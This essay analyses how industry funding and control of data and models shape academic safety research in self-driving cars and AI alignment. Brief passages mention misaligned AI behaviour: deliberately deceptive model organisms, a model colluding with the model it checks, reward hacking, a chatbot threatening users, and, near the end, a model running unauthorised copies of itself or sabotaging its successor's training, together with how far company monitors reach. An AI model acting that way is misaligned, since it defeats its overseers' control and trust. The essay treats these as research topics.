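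Students benefit too. Argo had grown from three employees to about 400 by 2019, and a student who had worked with its cars would have had a good chance of a job there or at another self-driving company in Pittsburgh. Many students want such jobs, and society presumably gains if the engineers who build driverless cars have spent several years studying how the cars fail. But this hiring also makes it harder for universities to keep people who could check the companies' work, a problem that affects AI research generally.

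On balance, Argo's centre was probably good for driving research, and even for driving safety, but it was a much less convincing way to find out whether Argo's cars were safe.

### Toyota and MIT study the driver

Some companies have set up programmes specifically for safety. Toyota created its Collaborative Safety Research Center in 2011. In about its first five years, the centre completed 44 projects with 23 universities, which led to more than 200 papers. In 2017 Toyota began a second programme, worth $35 million over five years. UC San Diego reports that the new programme's first 11 projects went to eight universities and a children's hospital, and that Toyota promised to make the results public.

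San Diego's project was on the handover of control between driver and car, a topic the Computing Community Consortium later left off its list of priorities. Mohan Trivedi's lab planned to build a model that predicts how control should pass back and forth. Toyota supplied two cars fitted with sensors, which the lab had already used to study drivers on real roads. Other projects examined how to detect a driver's physical state, how to combine automatic braking with systems that protect people in a crash, and how to analyse data from ordinary driving.

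Toyota sells cars to people who drive them, which explains its choice of topics. A distracted driver or a badly designed handover is a problem with its own product. Argo was building fleet vehicles to operate without drivers, so it had little reason to study handovers. The difference between the two programmes may therefore reflect what each company planned to sell more than how much it cared about public safety. Toyota also paid for the kind of research that Argo later did. In 2015 it gave labs at MIT and Stanford $25 million each, and perception and decision-making were among the labs' main subjects.

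MIT's Advanced Vehicle Technology Consortium, whose members include carmakers, suppliers and insurers, studies how people use driver assistance and automation. It has more than 25 members and has collected hundreds of terabytes of data since 2015, according to MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025). Having many members should make it less vulnerable than the Argo centre to one company's change of plan.

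The consortium is less open with its results than Toyota promised to be. At the tenth-anniversary event, its founder Bryan Reimer said that it presents research to its members, supports their "strategic and policy initiatives", and has published "select outcomes". Members can reasonably expect something for their fees, but an outsider who reads only the published results can't know whether the unpublished ones are less interesting or more worrying.

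Company funding hasn't made Reimer afraid to criticize carmakers' products, though. A speaker at the event quoted his description of Level 3 systems, which hand control back to a driver, as "an engineer's dream and a plaintiff attorney's next yacht". Carmakers sell or plan to sell these systems, and a researcher afraid of offending them would probably have put it more mildly.

### What a Stanford membership buys

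Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, joined the Stanford Center for AI Safety in June 2025. Membership lets the company sponsor, collaborate on and co-author research, and see findings as they emerge, according to Torc's *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025).

Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* requires industrial affiliates programmes to share results broadly and leave professors free to choose their topics. Companies' fees go into a common pool. Under an older version of the rules, a company could not direct its fee to a particular professor or ask for deliverables, and it had to sign a sponsored research agreement if it wanted a specific project.

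The centre's sales pitch sounds rather different. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Partnership & Membership Program* (2026) sets out three levels of membership.

| Annual fee | Research themes a member can engage with | Access to students for recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | None | No |
| $150,000 | One | Yes |
| $300,000 | Two | Yes |

The document promises companies "direct influence on research direction". It says that top-level members work with professors to define flagship projects on the companies' "most pressing" safety problems. Members can also ask for additional money to support a particular area or a named professor, but the programme's director decides where it goes.

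These promises don't quite contradict the rules, because a professor can talk to a company about its problems and still decline to study them. But the company is paying for the conversation, and a professor whose centre depends on annual renewals has a reason to take an interest in those problems. The document lists Torc as a "core" member, a level that no longer has a listed price. Under the Stanford Center for AI Safety's earlier terms, core members paid $300,000 a year, helped define the research agenda and sat on the centre's board of advisors.

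In FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025), Torc's safety director, Jerry Lopez, described the two topics that interest the company. In the first, researchers give a language model images from the road along with images from a truck's training data, and ask whether the road images contain anything the truck may not recognise. His examples include a tumbleweed and a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. The second is adaptive stress testing, in which researchers simulate fog, dirt and other sensor problems to see whether the truck can still plan a safe path.

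Both topics fit Torc's needs closely, but Torc seems to have found researchers who were already doing what it wanted. Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the centre's directors, had helped develop adaptive stress testing before Torc joined, and the method had already helped the US aviation regulator with collision avoidance. Marco Pavone, whose work on the first topic Lopez praised, also belonged to the centre. Any influence Torc has on these researchers would appear in their later work.

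### A company on the board

The Institute for Automated Mobility, which Arizona announced in 2018, gave a company a direct role in governing research. Its seven founding partners were Intel, three state agencies and the state's three public universities. Claims Journal reports that each partner got a seat on the board, and that the partners would determine the research priorities and "targeted outcomes". They could also sponsor additional research of their own.

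Intel held one seat in seven, so it could hardly dictate the agenda if every seat had an equal vote. But unlike the other partners, it brought a ready-made definition of safe driving. Its subsidiary Mobileye had developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for how a vehicle should behave and respond to danger, and Intel offered it to the partners as a "starting point".

A formal model is useful because researchers can check whether a car obeys it, but it can also narrow what they study. A rule about following distance works only if the car has detected the vehicle ahead, and a researcher who spends three years refining the rule isn't studying why cars fail to detect things. If the universities adopted Mobileye's model, Intel could have shaped their research more by supplying it than by voting on the board. The announcement describes plans, so it doesn't show whether the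 universities adopted the model.

The state agencies' seats may also have broadened the agenda. The institute planned research on liability, compensation after crashes and safety standards. The police and transport departments were to build a centre for coordinating emergency services with automated vehicles, whereas engineers at a car company might not have included the police.

### The safety problems that are missing

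| Programme | Main topics | Safety problems missing from its topics |
|---|---|---|
| Argo AI and Carnegie Mellon | Perception, prediction, learning, simulation, some validation | Safety cases, remote help, shared records of near misses |
| Toyota's safety centre | Handovers, drivers' physical state, crash protection, driving data | Cars without drivers, safety cases |
| MIT's consortium | How drivers use assistance and automation | Cars without drivers, remote help |
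| Torc and Stanford | Unfamiliar objects, unreliable sensors | Remote help, shared records of near misses |
| Arizona's institute | Liability, standards, emergency services | Failures of perception, remote help |

The programmes fill many of one another's gaps. Toyota and MIT study human drivers, whom Argo and Torc want to replace, and Arizona's agencies cover some of the legal questions that all four leave out. A regulator who looked only at Argo's centre would underestimate what companies will pay for.

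None of the programmes lists remote help for stuck vehicles, or a public record of near misses that combines many companies' data. Cities and university engineers asked the US government for both in 2025. Safety cases are nearly absent too, although Arizona's work on standards may have touched on them. Companies may prefer to handle remote help and safety cases internally because both involve confidential details of how their vehicles work. Companies also have commercial reasons not to share data on near misses.

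These lists come mostly from announcements, which tend to mention the most exciting projects, so a few of the missing topics may be part of broader ones. For example, Toyota's work on driving data could easily include near misses. The professors may also have had little interest in those topics. To find out whether sponsors turned such projects down, someone would need the proposals that never became agreements, which universities and companies have little reason to publish.

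## Company influence on which alignment problems get studied

Argo AI influenced Carnegie Mellon's research mainly by paying for it. Frontier AI companies pay academics too, but they also publish much of the best-known alignment research, so they may influence professors who have never taken their money.

Critics of company influence claim that companies fund research that suits them, that this funding changes what academics study, and that it biases what academics find. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a company might fund a professor who would have studied the same topic anyway and who reports the results honestly. There is fairly good evidence that companies fund research that suits them, but much less that their money changes what academics study. The evidence of biased findings comes almost entirely from other industries.

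### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, a public research database. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

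To find the safety research, they first kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" or "alignment", which removed about half. A language model then rejected most of the rest. That left 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", 795 from universities and 383 from companies. The model also assigned each paper to one of eight topics: alignment, testing and evaluation, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, policy, AI agents, and risks that appear after a product's release.

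Most of the study's results are based on fractions of papers, because many papers also have authors from other institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. The study leaves out the other half unless the remaining two authors work at one of the ten other institutions it covers. This reduces the count of safety papers from 1,178 to 693 and the count of all papers from 9,439 to 5,105, although every paper is still included.

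On the adjusted figures, safety and reliability research makes up about 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies aren't neglecting safety in general. But their safety papers cluster in alignment and in testing and evaluation, both of which grew quickly. Universities produce most of the research on ethics and bias. The companies published little on policy or on risks after release, and very little on agents.

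"Alignment" here includes making a model functional and helpful, so a paper on building a better chatbot can count. Companies' enthusiasm for alignment is therefore partly enthusiasm for ordinary product development.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to specific risks. The percentages below are shares of each group's total output.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
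|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and reward hacking | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

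Together, these subjects appear in about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The table supports a milder conclusion than that of Strauss and colleagues, who write that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed models. Companies devote a smaller share of their papers than universities do to medicine and misinformation, but twice as large a share to accuracy and about the same share to persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Universities have no customers to lose over such research but also do little of it, perhaps because they lack the companies' data on how people use the models.

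The pattern fits the idea that companies prefer problems whose solutions improve their products. A company can sell a chatbot more easily if it invents fewer facts, while a paper on how the chatbot spreads misinformation mostly helps the company's critics.

These counts are rough. A search for words like "hospital" and "clinician" can miss a paper about people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and only 26% of the medical papers it found concerned safety. Companies also know more than they publish. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding research back to stay competitive. Strauss and colleagues belong to the AI Disclosures Project and want companies to open their usage data to outsiders, so their counts deserve more trust than the way they characterize them.

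Besides profit, Strauss and colleagues suggest that the companies' choices reflect a philosophy, concerned with existential risk, that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. They say this philosophy shaped the companies first and then reached universities through centres such as Stuart Russell's at Berkeley. But Russell's centre was founded with a grant from what is now Coefficient Giving in 2016, when OpenAI was a year old and Anthropic didn't exist. Companies and academics may have similar agendas partly because they had similar beliefs and donors from the start.

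### The citation gap

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Across all generative AI research, Google DeepMind alone has more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities compared. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimate that a company paper on generative AI had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

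Average citations per paper vary a lot among companies. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 and Anthropic's 131, but Microsoft's averaged only 32, about the same as the University of Washington's 30. A few papers also account for much of the citation totals. The dataset seems to omit OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, more than all of MIT's papers in the study combined.

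Companies can influence academic research without funding it, through work that academics cite. Once a company's method is famous, other researchers can extend it, compare their own methods with it or criticize it. An academic who studies the flaws in OpenAI's training method is working on a problem that OpenAI made important, even if OpenAI has never funded them.

Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied in a comment on a Princeton CITP blog post, *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* He compared the big AI laboratories to Bell Labs and said that people cite their papers because they employ many outstanding researchers. Companies have also hired so many professors that academically minded people may be setting the companies' agendas, rather than executives setting academics' agendas.

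This reply is persuasive for alignment. Company researchers did much of the most widely used work, including Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on an AI's judgements of how well its answers follow written principles. Academics study these methods because they work on today's models. It would be odd to wish the companies had published less of this research or done it worse.

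Good research can still pull a field in one direction. If companies do excellent work on the problems they care about, students will find it easier to start on those than on a problem with no code, no data and no famous paper to improve on. We would expect to see the citation gap if this were happening, but also if academics had independently chosen the same problems. Dietterich thinks there is wide agreement on many technical goals, such as making models more robust and easier to interpret, and says that where people agree there is no issue of control. Dietterich is more worried about research on who gains and loses power from AI, where academics have to act as a counterweight to companies.

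### What companies might leave undone

GiveWell passed over driving research in 2014 because it expected companies to pay for most of it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify the AI safety research that companies would do anyway, so that other funders could avoid duplicating it. They found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

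Of these papers, 39% were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 24% about interpretability, 13% about robustness to unusual inputs, and 11% about tests for dangerous capabilities. Only 11 papers covered the other seven topics.

Delaney and colleagues considered whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does well on these criteria because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. The researchers predicted that three topics would probably progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, academics or others outside the companies.

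| Topic | Company papers | Why companies might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | It could alarm the public, encourage regulation and create legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | When several companies' models fail together, it is hard to know whom to blame |
| Safety by design | 2 | It pays off late, if at all, and current methods already sell |

A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, to test whether safety techniques remove it. A company that builds one creates evidence that its kind of product can be dangerous, and a court might later ask why the company didn't act on that evidence. Multi-agent safety studies what can go wrong when AI systems interact, such as when they fail to cooperate or when a model colludes with another model it is supposed to check. Safety by design looks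 for alternatives to today's methods so that developers could prove a system is safe, rather than only search for bad behaviour and find none.

The forecast considered companies' incentives as well as how few papers each topic had. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on AI control, which Redwood Research studies, but they expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising, because it did not conflict with the companies' interests. They expected more company work on honesty, power-seeking and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) as well.

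The counts are a weak basis for forecasts, since one more paper would have doubled the total for model organisms. The main search included only papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. It missed some of Google DeepMind's work on cooperation between AI systems, so the zero for multi-agent safety is too low. Anthropic's researchers had pioneered model organisms despite the incentives, and Delaney and colleagues recognised that this work might continue.

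Strauss and colleagues' data partly test the forecast, but they cover only its first eight months. Companies' work on agent safety was still "notably absent" in March 2025, which supports the forecast for multi-agent safety, although the agent safety category also includes research on single agents. The data can't show what happened to model organisms, because Strauss and colleagues classified research on deception and reward hacking under alignment, which was growing fast.

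Safety by design has at least had funding from outside the companies. A British government agency committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and the control theorists who won NSF's awards were doing related work. Determining how far the three topics had come by late 2026 would require a new count of company papers, with a separate category for each topic.

### How companies reach academics

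Companies that give gifts and fellowships usually let academics choose their own topics, but they still decide which academics to fund. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, found that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships. Yet a database search found only 472 papers in which independent academics acknowledged money from Meta.

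These two numbers don't show that most recipients hide the money, because they count different things. One fellow might publish ten papers with Meta's support and another none. There is better evidence of confusion about the rules in several papers where authors thanked a company for funding and then declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think most such researchers aren't being deceptive and just don't see the money as relevant.

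Some professors also work for companies or have founded them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines an article in which seventeen authors argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence before committing to strict AI rules. Five of them had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. These five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what they were.

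The five might have argued the same thing without their company jobs, and someone who has built AI products may well know more about how to regulate them. But a politician who saw only their university affiliations would probably have assumed the article came from disinterested academics.

Companies also sponsor the conferences where computer scientists publish much of their research. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) counted 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies at 172 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024. The share of conferences with a company sponsor rose from under half to over 70% in the late 2000s. The number of different sponsors almost doubled in the late 2010s, then fell moderately after 2020, possibly because of the pandemic. Fewer than a fifth of the companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships.

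Machine learning and computer vision conferences gained the most sponsors. One vision conference had more than 100 in 2017, while conferences on the theory of computation attracted fewer distinct companies than before. This is good evidence that companies support the fields they can use, but not that sponsorship made those fields grow, because companies would also have sponsored conferences in fields that were already growing in order to recruit. Wang counted sponsors, not the amounts they gave, and didn't test whether the papers' topics changed.

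Princeton CITP found that a company that gave at least $50,000 to a 2021 conference on human–computer interaction would have received 34 separate benefits. Top sponsors of such events can get private meeting rooms and access to databases of attendees interested in jobs. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and DeepMind were six of the ten companies that sponsored the largest number of different conferences in 2019–2021.

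Dietterich replied that registration fees covered the core costs of every conference he had been involved with, and that company money paid for extras, such as students' travel, that organisers could cut if necessary. If so, a conference has little reason to reject a paper that criticises a sponsor such as Google. Another commenter pointed out that companies spend far more on hiring researchers than on sponsoring their conferences. Both points suggest that sponsorship is one of the weaker routes of influence.

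### Papers that companies paid for

We can learn little about individual papers from conference sponsorship. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, tried to find out who had paid for each of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. They used the funders named in the acknowledgements and went through 78,333 names to identify the companies.

The share of papers that reported company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The true share is probably higher, since some authors forget to mention funding and many don't acknowledge help such as free computing power.

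| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The median company-funded paper had nearly twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit funding. The study also reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. It calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. Company-funded papers had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each, while papers with other funding had an h-index of 893. The medians are a fairer comparison because a larger group usually has a higher h-index, so its papers need more citations to count as highly cited.

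The gap also doesn't show that company money makes papers better or more influential, because companies may pick professors who are already famous or topics that are already popular. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation. That figure should be about 1.8%, because the share explained is the square of the correlation.

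Their title also mentions "greater insularity", because company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers more than the rest of the field does. But papers in every funding group favoured citing their own group, and company-funded papers did so the least. The differences in subject were also small. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in papers with none. If company money were pulling academics towards very different topics, we might expect a bigger gap. However, the data end in 2022 and cover AI as a whole, so they could easily miss a large effect on alignment, which was a tiny part of the field.

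### How funding could change a field without changing anyone's mind

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods or topics it likes and does not interfere with their work. The funded researchers then have more successful careers than their peers.

Suppose that half of a field studies how to train models to be helpful, and half studies how chatbots affect lonely people. Companies fund 40% of the first half, and each funded professor trains two successors instead of one. If the successors keep their teachers' topics and companies keep funding the same proportion, the helpfulness researchers' share of the field after $n$ generations is

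$$s_n = \frac{1.4^n}{1.4^n + 1}$$

It rises from 50% to 58% after one generation and 66% after two, although no professor has changed topic. These numbers are invented, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a real case from medicine. Drug companies funded heart researchers whose methods tended to make anti-arrhythmic drugs look safe and effective, and those researchers often became prominent.

Most attempts to measure influence by asking professors whether a company had told them what to do would miss this process, because the professors could all truthfully say no. The difference between selection and influence also depends on whether we measure individual professors or the whole field. A company that only selects may have a large effect on the field's agenda without changing any one professor's.

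The best evidence that funding changes what individual academics work on is still Myers's study of targeted NIH grants, which are government funding, not company funding. A similar study of company fellowships would need the names of rejected applicants, which companies have no obvious reason to share.

### The comparison with tobacco

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies with the tobacco industry. They argued that both used research funding to look socially responsible, sway universities' decisions, influence scientists' questions and find sympathetic academics. Alluding to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they asked readers to imagine a huge health conference on the harms of tobacco, paid for largely by tobacco companies, where many speakers had taken the companies' money.

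The history of industry-funded research gives good reasons for suspicion. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research showing that scientists funded by tobacco companies were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Reviews by researchers funded by the soft-drinks industry were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity, and studies funded by drug and device makers routinely found the funders' products more effective. Tobacco companies also funded accurate and important research on how asbestos causes lung cancer, which took attention away from cigarettes.

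Their evidence about technology companies comes mostly from social media. In one study of how leaving Meta's platform affected people during the 2020 US election, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. The result was statistically significant on its own ($p = 0.015$), but not after the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested. This correction is good practice, because a study that tests dozens of effects will find some by chance. They object that Meta's researchers had used looser standards in papers on the platform's benefits. The criticism is fair, but a few studies with different designs can't establish a pattern.

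The comparison with tobacco is weaker for alignment. Cigarette makers wanted scientists to give a particular answer to a factual question because the true answer threatened their whole business. Much alignment research is about how to make a model do what its developer intends, and a company that gets a false answer ends up with a worse product. The comparison fits better when the truth could reduce a company's sales or lead to regulation, as with research on whether chatbots make teenagers depressed or whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

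Companies have published some unflattering results about their own methods. Anthropic's researchers reported that people's ratings can teach a model to prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. But Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. We can't tell from published papers which is more typical, because they don't include the embarrassing results that companies withhold.

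### Philosophers ask for disclosure

Philosophers study what AI systems ought to do, and companies increasingly want their help. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science who co-wrote the paper on industrial selection, says in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) that there has been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the last five years. O'Connor and Craig Callender of UC San Diego have written an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose such connections.

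Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) lists what authors would disclose, including jobs, grants, investments, unpaid consulting, access to a company's data or models, and close personal relationships with its employees. The letter had about 170 signatures by 6 July 2026, when O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026). A commenter wrote that editors of *The Journal of Philosophy* would consider the letter before they reopened submissions the next month.

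Even philosophers with industry connections mostly accepted the principle of disclosure. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to it but worried that journals might later refuse to review papers with industry connections. Callender replied that the letter asks only for transparency, but added that cutting ties is sometimes right, as with tobacco. Patrick Lin signed the letter but warned that tracing who had paid for every conference trip over twenty years would be impossible.

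Victor Kumar, another philosopher, also accepted disclosure but thought the letter focused on the wrong bias. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, published in Open Questions, he argues that most AI ethics is already hostile to AI because journals and grant-makers reward people who find problems with it, so a few enthusiasts with company money would make the field more balanced. He also says that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding and favours research on social justice, distorts philosophy more than Google does.

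Callender replied that a biased minority can still do a lot of harm. Public and non-profit sources funded most of the research that linked smoking to cancer, but the industry's scientists still had an outsized effect on the public debate. Both could be right, since Kumar is mainly describing what philosophers read and Callender is mainly describing what politicians hear. Kumar's point about Mellon is a good reason to require disclosure from everyone, which the letter also recommends. The point also applies to alignment, where a professor may depend more on Coefficient Giving than on any company.

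Disclosure wouldn't stop industrial selection, because a professor can disclose a grant and still owe a career to it. It may be more useful to researchers who want to measure company influence. Gnewuch and Ruas had to rely on what authors chose to acknowledge. If journals recorded grants, jobs and model access with dates, researchers could check whether academics changed topics before or after their ties to a company began.

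## Who controls the data, vehicles and models that research needs

Disclosure rules can reveal which academics use a company's data or models, but not which academics wanted them and couldn't get them. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know why robotaxis sometimes brake late for cyclists at dusk. The student needs recordings of near misses, which only the companies have. After a few unanswered emails, the student writes a thesis on detecting cyclists in public video instead. The thesis may be good, but it answers a different question, because a car can detect a cyclist and still brake late.

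In this hypothetical case, no funder rejected the first project and no company asked for the second. The student could have applied to another funder, but only the company had the records of how its cars behave. This kind of influence is hard to measure because a project dropped after a few emails leaves no paper or rejected proposal.

### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why companies so rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. It draws on interviews in 2023 with twelve people who work with these records, each from a different organisation. The interviews lasted 50 to 90 minutes. Six interviewees worked for carmakers or a supplier. The other six worked in specialised self-driving technology, and one of them was a professor at a university that focuses on driving.

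The interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful. One complained that autonomous cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting "the same data over and over". They also played down the usual objections to sharing, saying that most of their companies already blur faces and that they have tools for handling enormous amounts of data. Sandhaus and colleagues therefore suggest that privacy may be more an excuse for not sharing than a real obstacle.

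The interviewees worried more that the data would reveal how their companies design cars. What a company chooses to record shows what it considers dangerous. One team, for example, looked for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision. Recordings can also reveal how the sensors work, including those on unannounced prototypes. A collection of failures shows rivals where the system is weak and may raise awkward questions about legal responsibility.

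The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as something companies compete on, and one said, "The data is the new gold." Finding the few important seconds in a huge amount of ordinary driving data is expensive, and one company employed 600 to 700 people to label its data.

These interviews are good evidence of how engineers explain the secrecy, but weaker evidence of why executives choose it. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts, all with a Western perspective, and many were engineers and researchers who probably couldn't have authorised a data release. The interviewees may also overrate the value of their companies' data. None reported using outside safety-critical data to design cars, which could mean that rivals' data are less useful than people assume, or that hardly any are available.

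Academics make do with police and news reports, official crash reports, dashcam video from cars with human drivers, and simulations. Sandhaus and colleagues found no public collection of real safety-critical events from autonomous test vehicles. A simulator can produce thousands of crashes a day, and some programs search automatically for the situations that cause them, but the simulated cyclists behave only as their programmers allow. The heavy use of simulation is consistent with the idea that lack of access changes what academics study, but doesn't prove it, because many researchers would use simulation anyway for its low cost and safety.

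### What might persuade companies to share

Sandhaus and colleagues think that companies need a better reason to share data, whereas earlier proposals mostly offered them better tools for sharing it. One idea is for companies to build a common simulator and add situations that their own cars handled poorly, without sharing the recordings. A rival would learn that a cyclist swerving around an open car door is a hard case, but not how anyone's sensors or software dealt with it. Companies might take part to gain a say in how regulators test them, but the same motive could lead them to suggest tests that their cars already pass.

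One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model on their own data without handing it over. This could make cars safer, but academics would learn very little from it about why cars fail.

Universities could also act as intermediaries, receiving limited data for a particular safety purpose and publishing what they can. Several interviewees liked this option because it would help their company's reputation without giving the data directly to a competitor. Sandhaus and colleagues want academics to refuse any agreement that doesn't commit to publishing enough data for others to replicate the work. That would be a good rule if every university followed it, but if only one professor does, the company may sign with someone else.

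Last, they propose that governments separate what companies must share for safety from what they can keep secret, and help pay for preparing the data. This seems the most promising option, because no company would have to share before its competitors. Separating the two would be difficult, though, since the interviewees regarded even their definition of a dangerous event as a secret.

### Hundreds of driving datasets, and a few that people use

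Companies are more willing to publish recordings of ordinary driving, and academics collect many themselves. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 647 papers since 2012 that introduced a new real-world driving dataset. These datasets cover nearly 50 countries. To find the papers, they started with more than 26,000 that cited at least one of five famous datasets, used a language model to pick out those that seemed to contribute new data, and checked the results by hand.

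Most driving datasets get few citations. Research concentrates on KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe, and together the three cover a handful of cities in Germany, Singapore and the United States.

Yoo and colleagues argue that data from companies reflect the places and situations where the business case is strongest. A robotaxi company has little commercial reason to record rural roads in Southeast Asia or bad weather in sub-Saharan Africa. Academics who train and test their models on the company's data inherit its choice of places, even if it has never funded them.

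NVIDIA has published driving data from thousands of cities in 25 countries, though all of those countries are in Europe or North America, and Waymo has released a set of rare and difficult situations. Yoo and colleagues take seriously the opposing view that companies will solve this problem themselves by releasing bigger and more varied datasets, and they supply some of the evidence for it. NVIDIA's coverage fits the argument about incentives fairly well, since a company that hopes to supply many carmakers has reason to cover more ground than a robotaxi operator, but not the whole world.

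Researchers may also prefer the famous datasets because they are better. To test whether the neglected ones contain anything useful, Yoo and colleagues ran a recent driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, on data from foggy northern Europe and dense Indian traffic. The model misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered most. These were selected examples, so they don't show how often the model fails.

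Yoo and colleagues did report rates for a second, different task, in which they asked general-purpose vision-language models to name the weather in pictures from northern Europe. One model recognised light fog in 56 of 100 daytime pictures but only 9 of 100 taken at night. Some of its other mistakes may have been disagreements about labels, such as calling the weather snowy when snow was only on the ground. The neglected datasets clearly contain hard cases, but Yoo and colleagues admit that the field has no systematic way to separate the valuable ones from the poor ones.

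Academics could download many of these datasets but mostly don't, so lack of access can't be the only reason the datasets are little used. Some have broken links or awkward formats, and researchers also expect results on a famous benchmark to be easier to publish.

Company control of driving data is a good explanation for the shortage of crash data. A university can put sensors on a car and drive it through fog, but it can't easily collect data on serious crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers implies about one crash with a serious or fatal injury per 4.5 million miles. At that rate, a university car driven 20,000 miles a year would have one about every 225 years.

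### Three levels of access to a model

Alignment researchers start with an advantage over autonomous driving researchers because anyone can question a chatbot. What else they can learn depends on what the developer lets them see.

| Level of access | What an academic can do | A safety question it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Send prompts and study the answers | Does the model change a correct answer when the user disagrees? |
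| Downloadable weights | Also inspect the model's internals, retrain it and repeat the same test on an identical copy | Do its safeguards survive further training? |
| Access inside a company | Also study training runs, unreleased models, raw reasoning and the company's monitoring | Does training reward the model for undermining oversight? |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Researchers who have them can run the model on their own computers, so they can repeat an experiment even if the company changes or withdraws the version on its website. This gives alignment researchers an advantage over driving researchers, who can't get their own copy of a robotaxi. But a professor who needs weights has to study a model whose developer has released them, and the results may not hold for a stronger model whose weights are private.

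Some questions can't be answered even with the weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, which is too late for some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally long before then, and a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or sabotage the training of its successor. Other risks depend on company procedures that can't be learned from the weights, such as whether monitors cover every place where the model is running.

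### Computing credits with a list of topics

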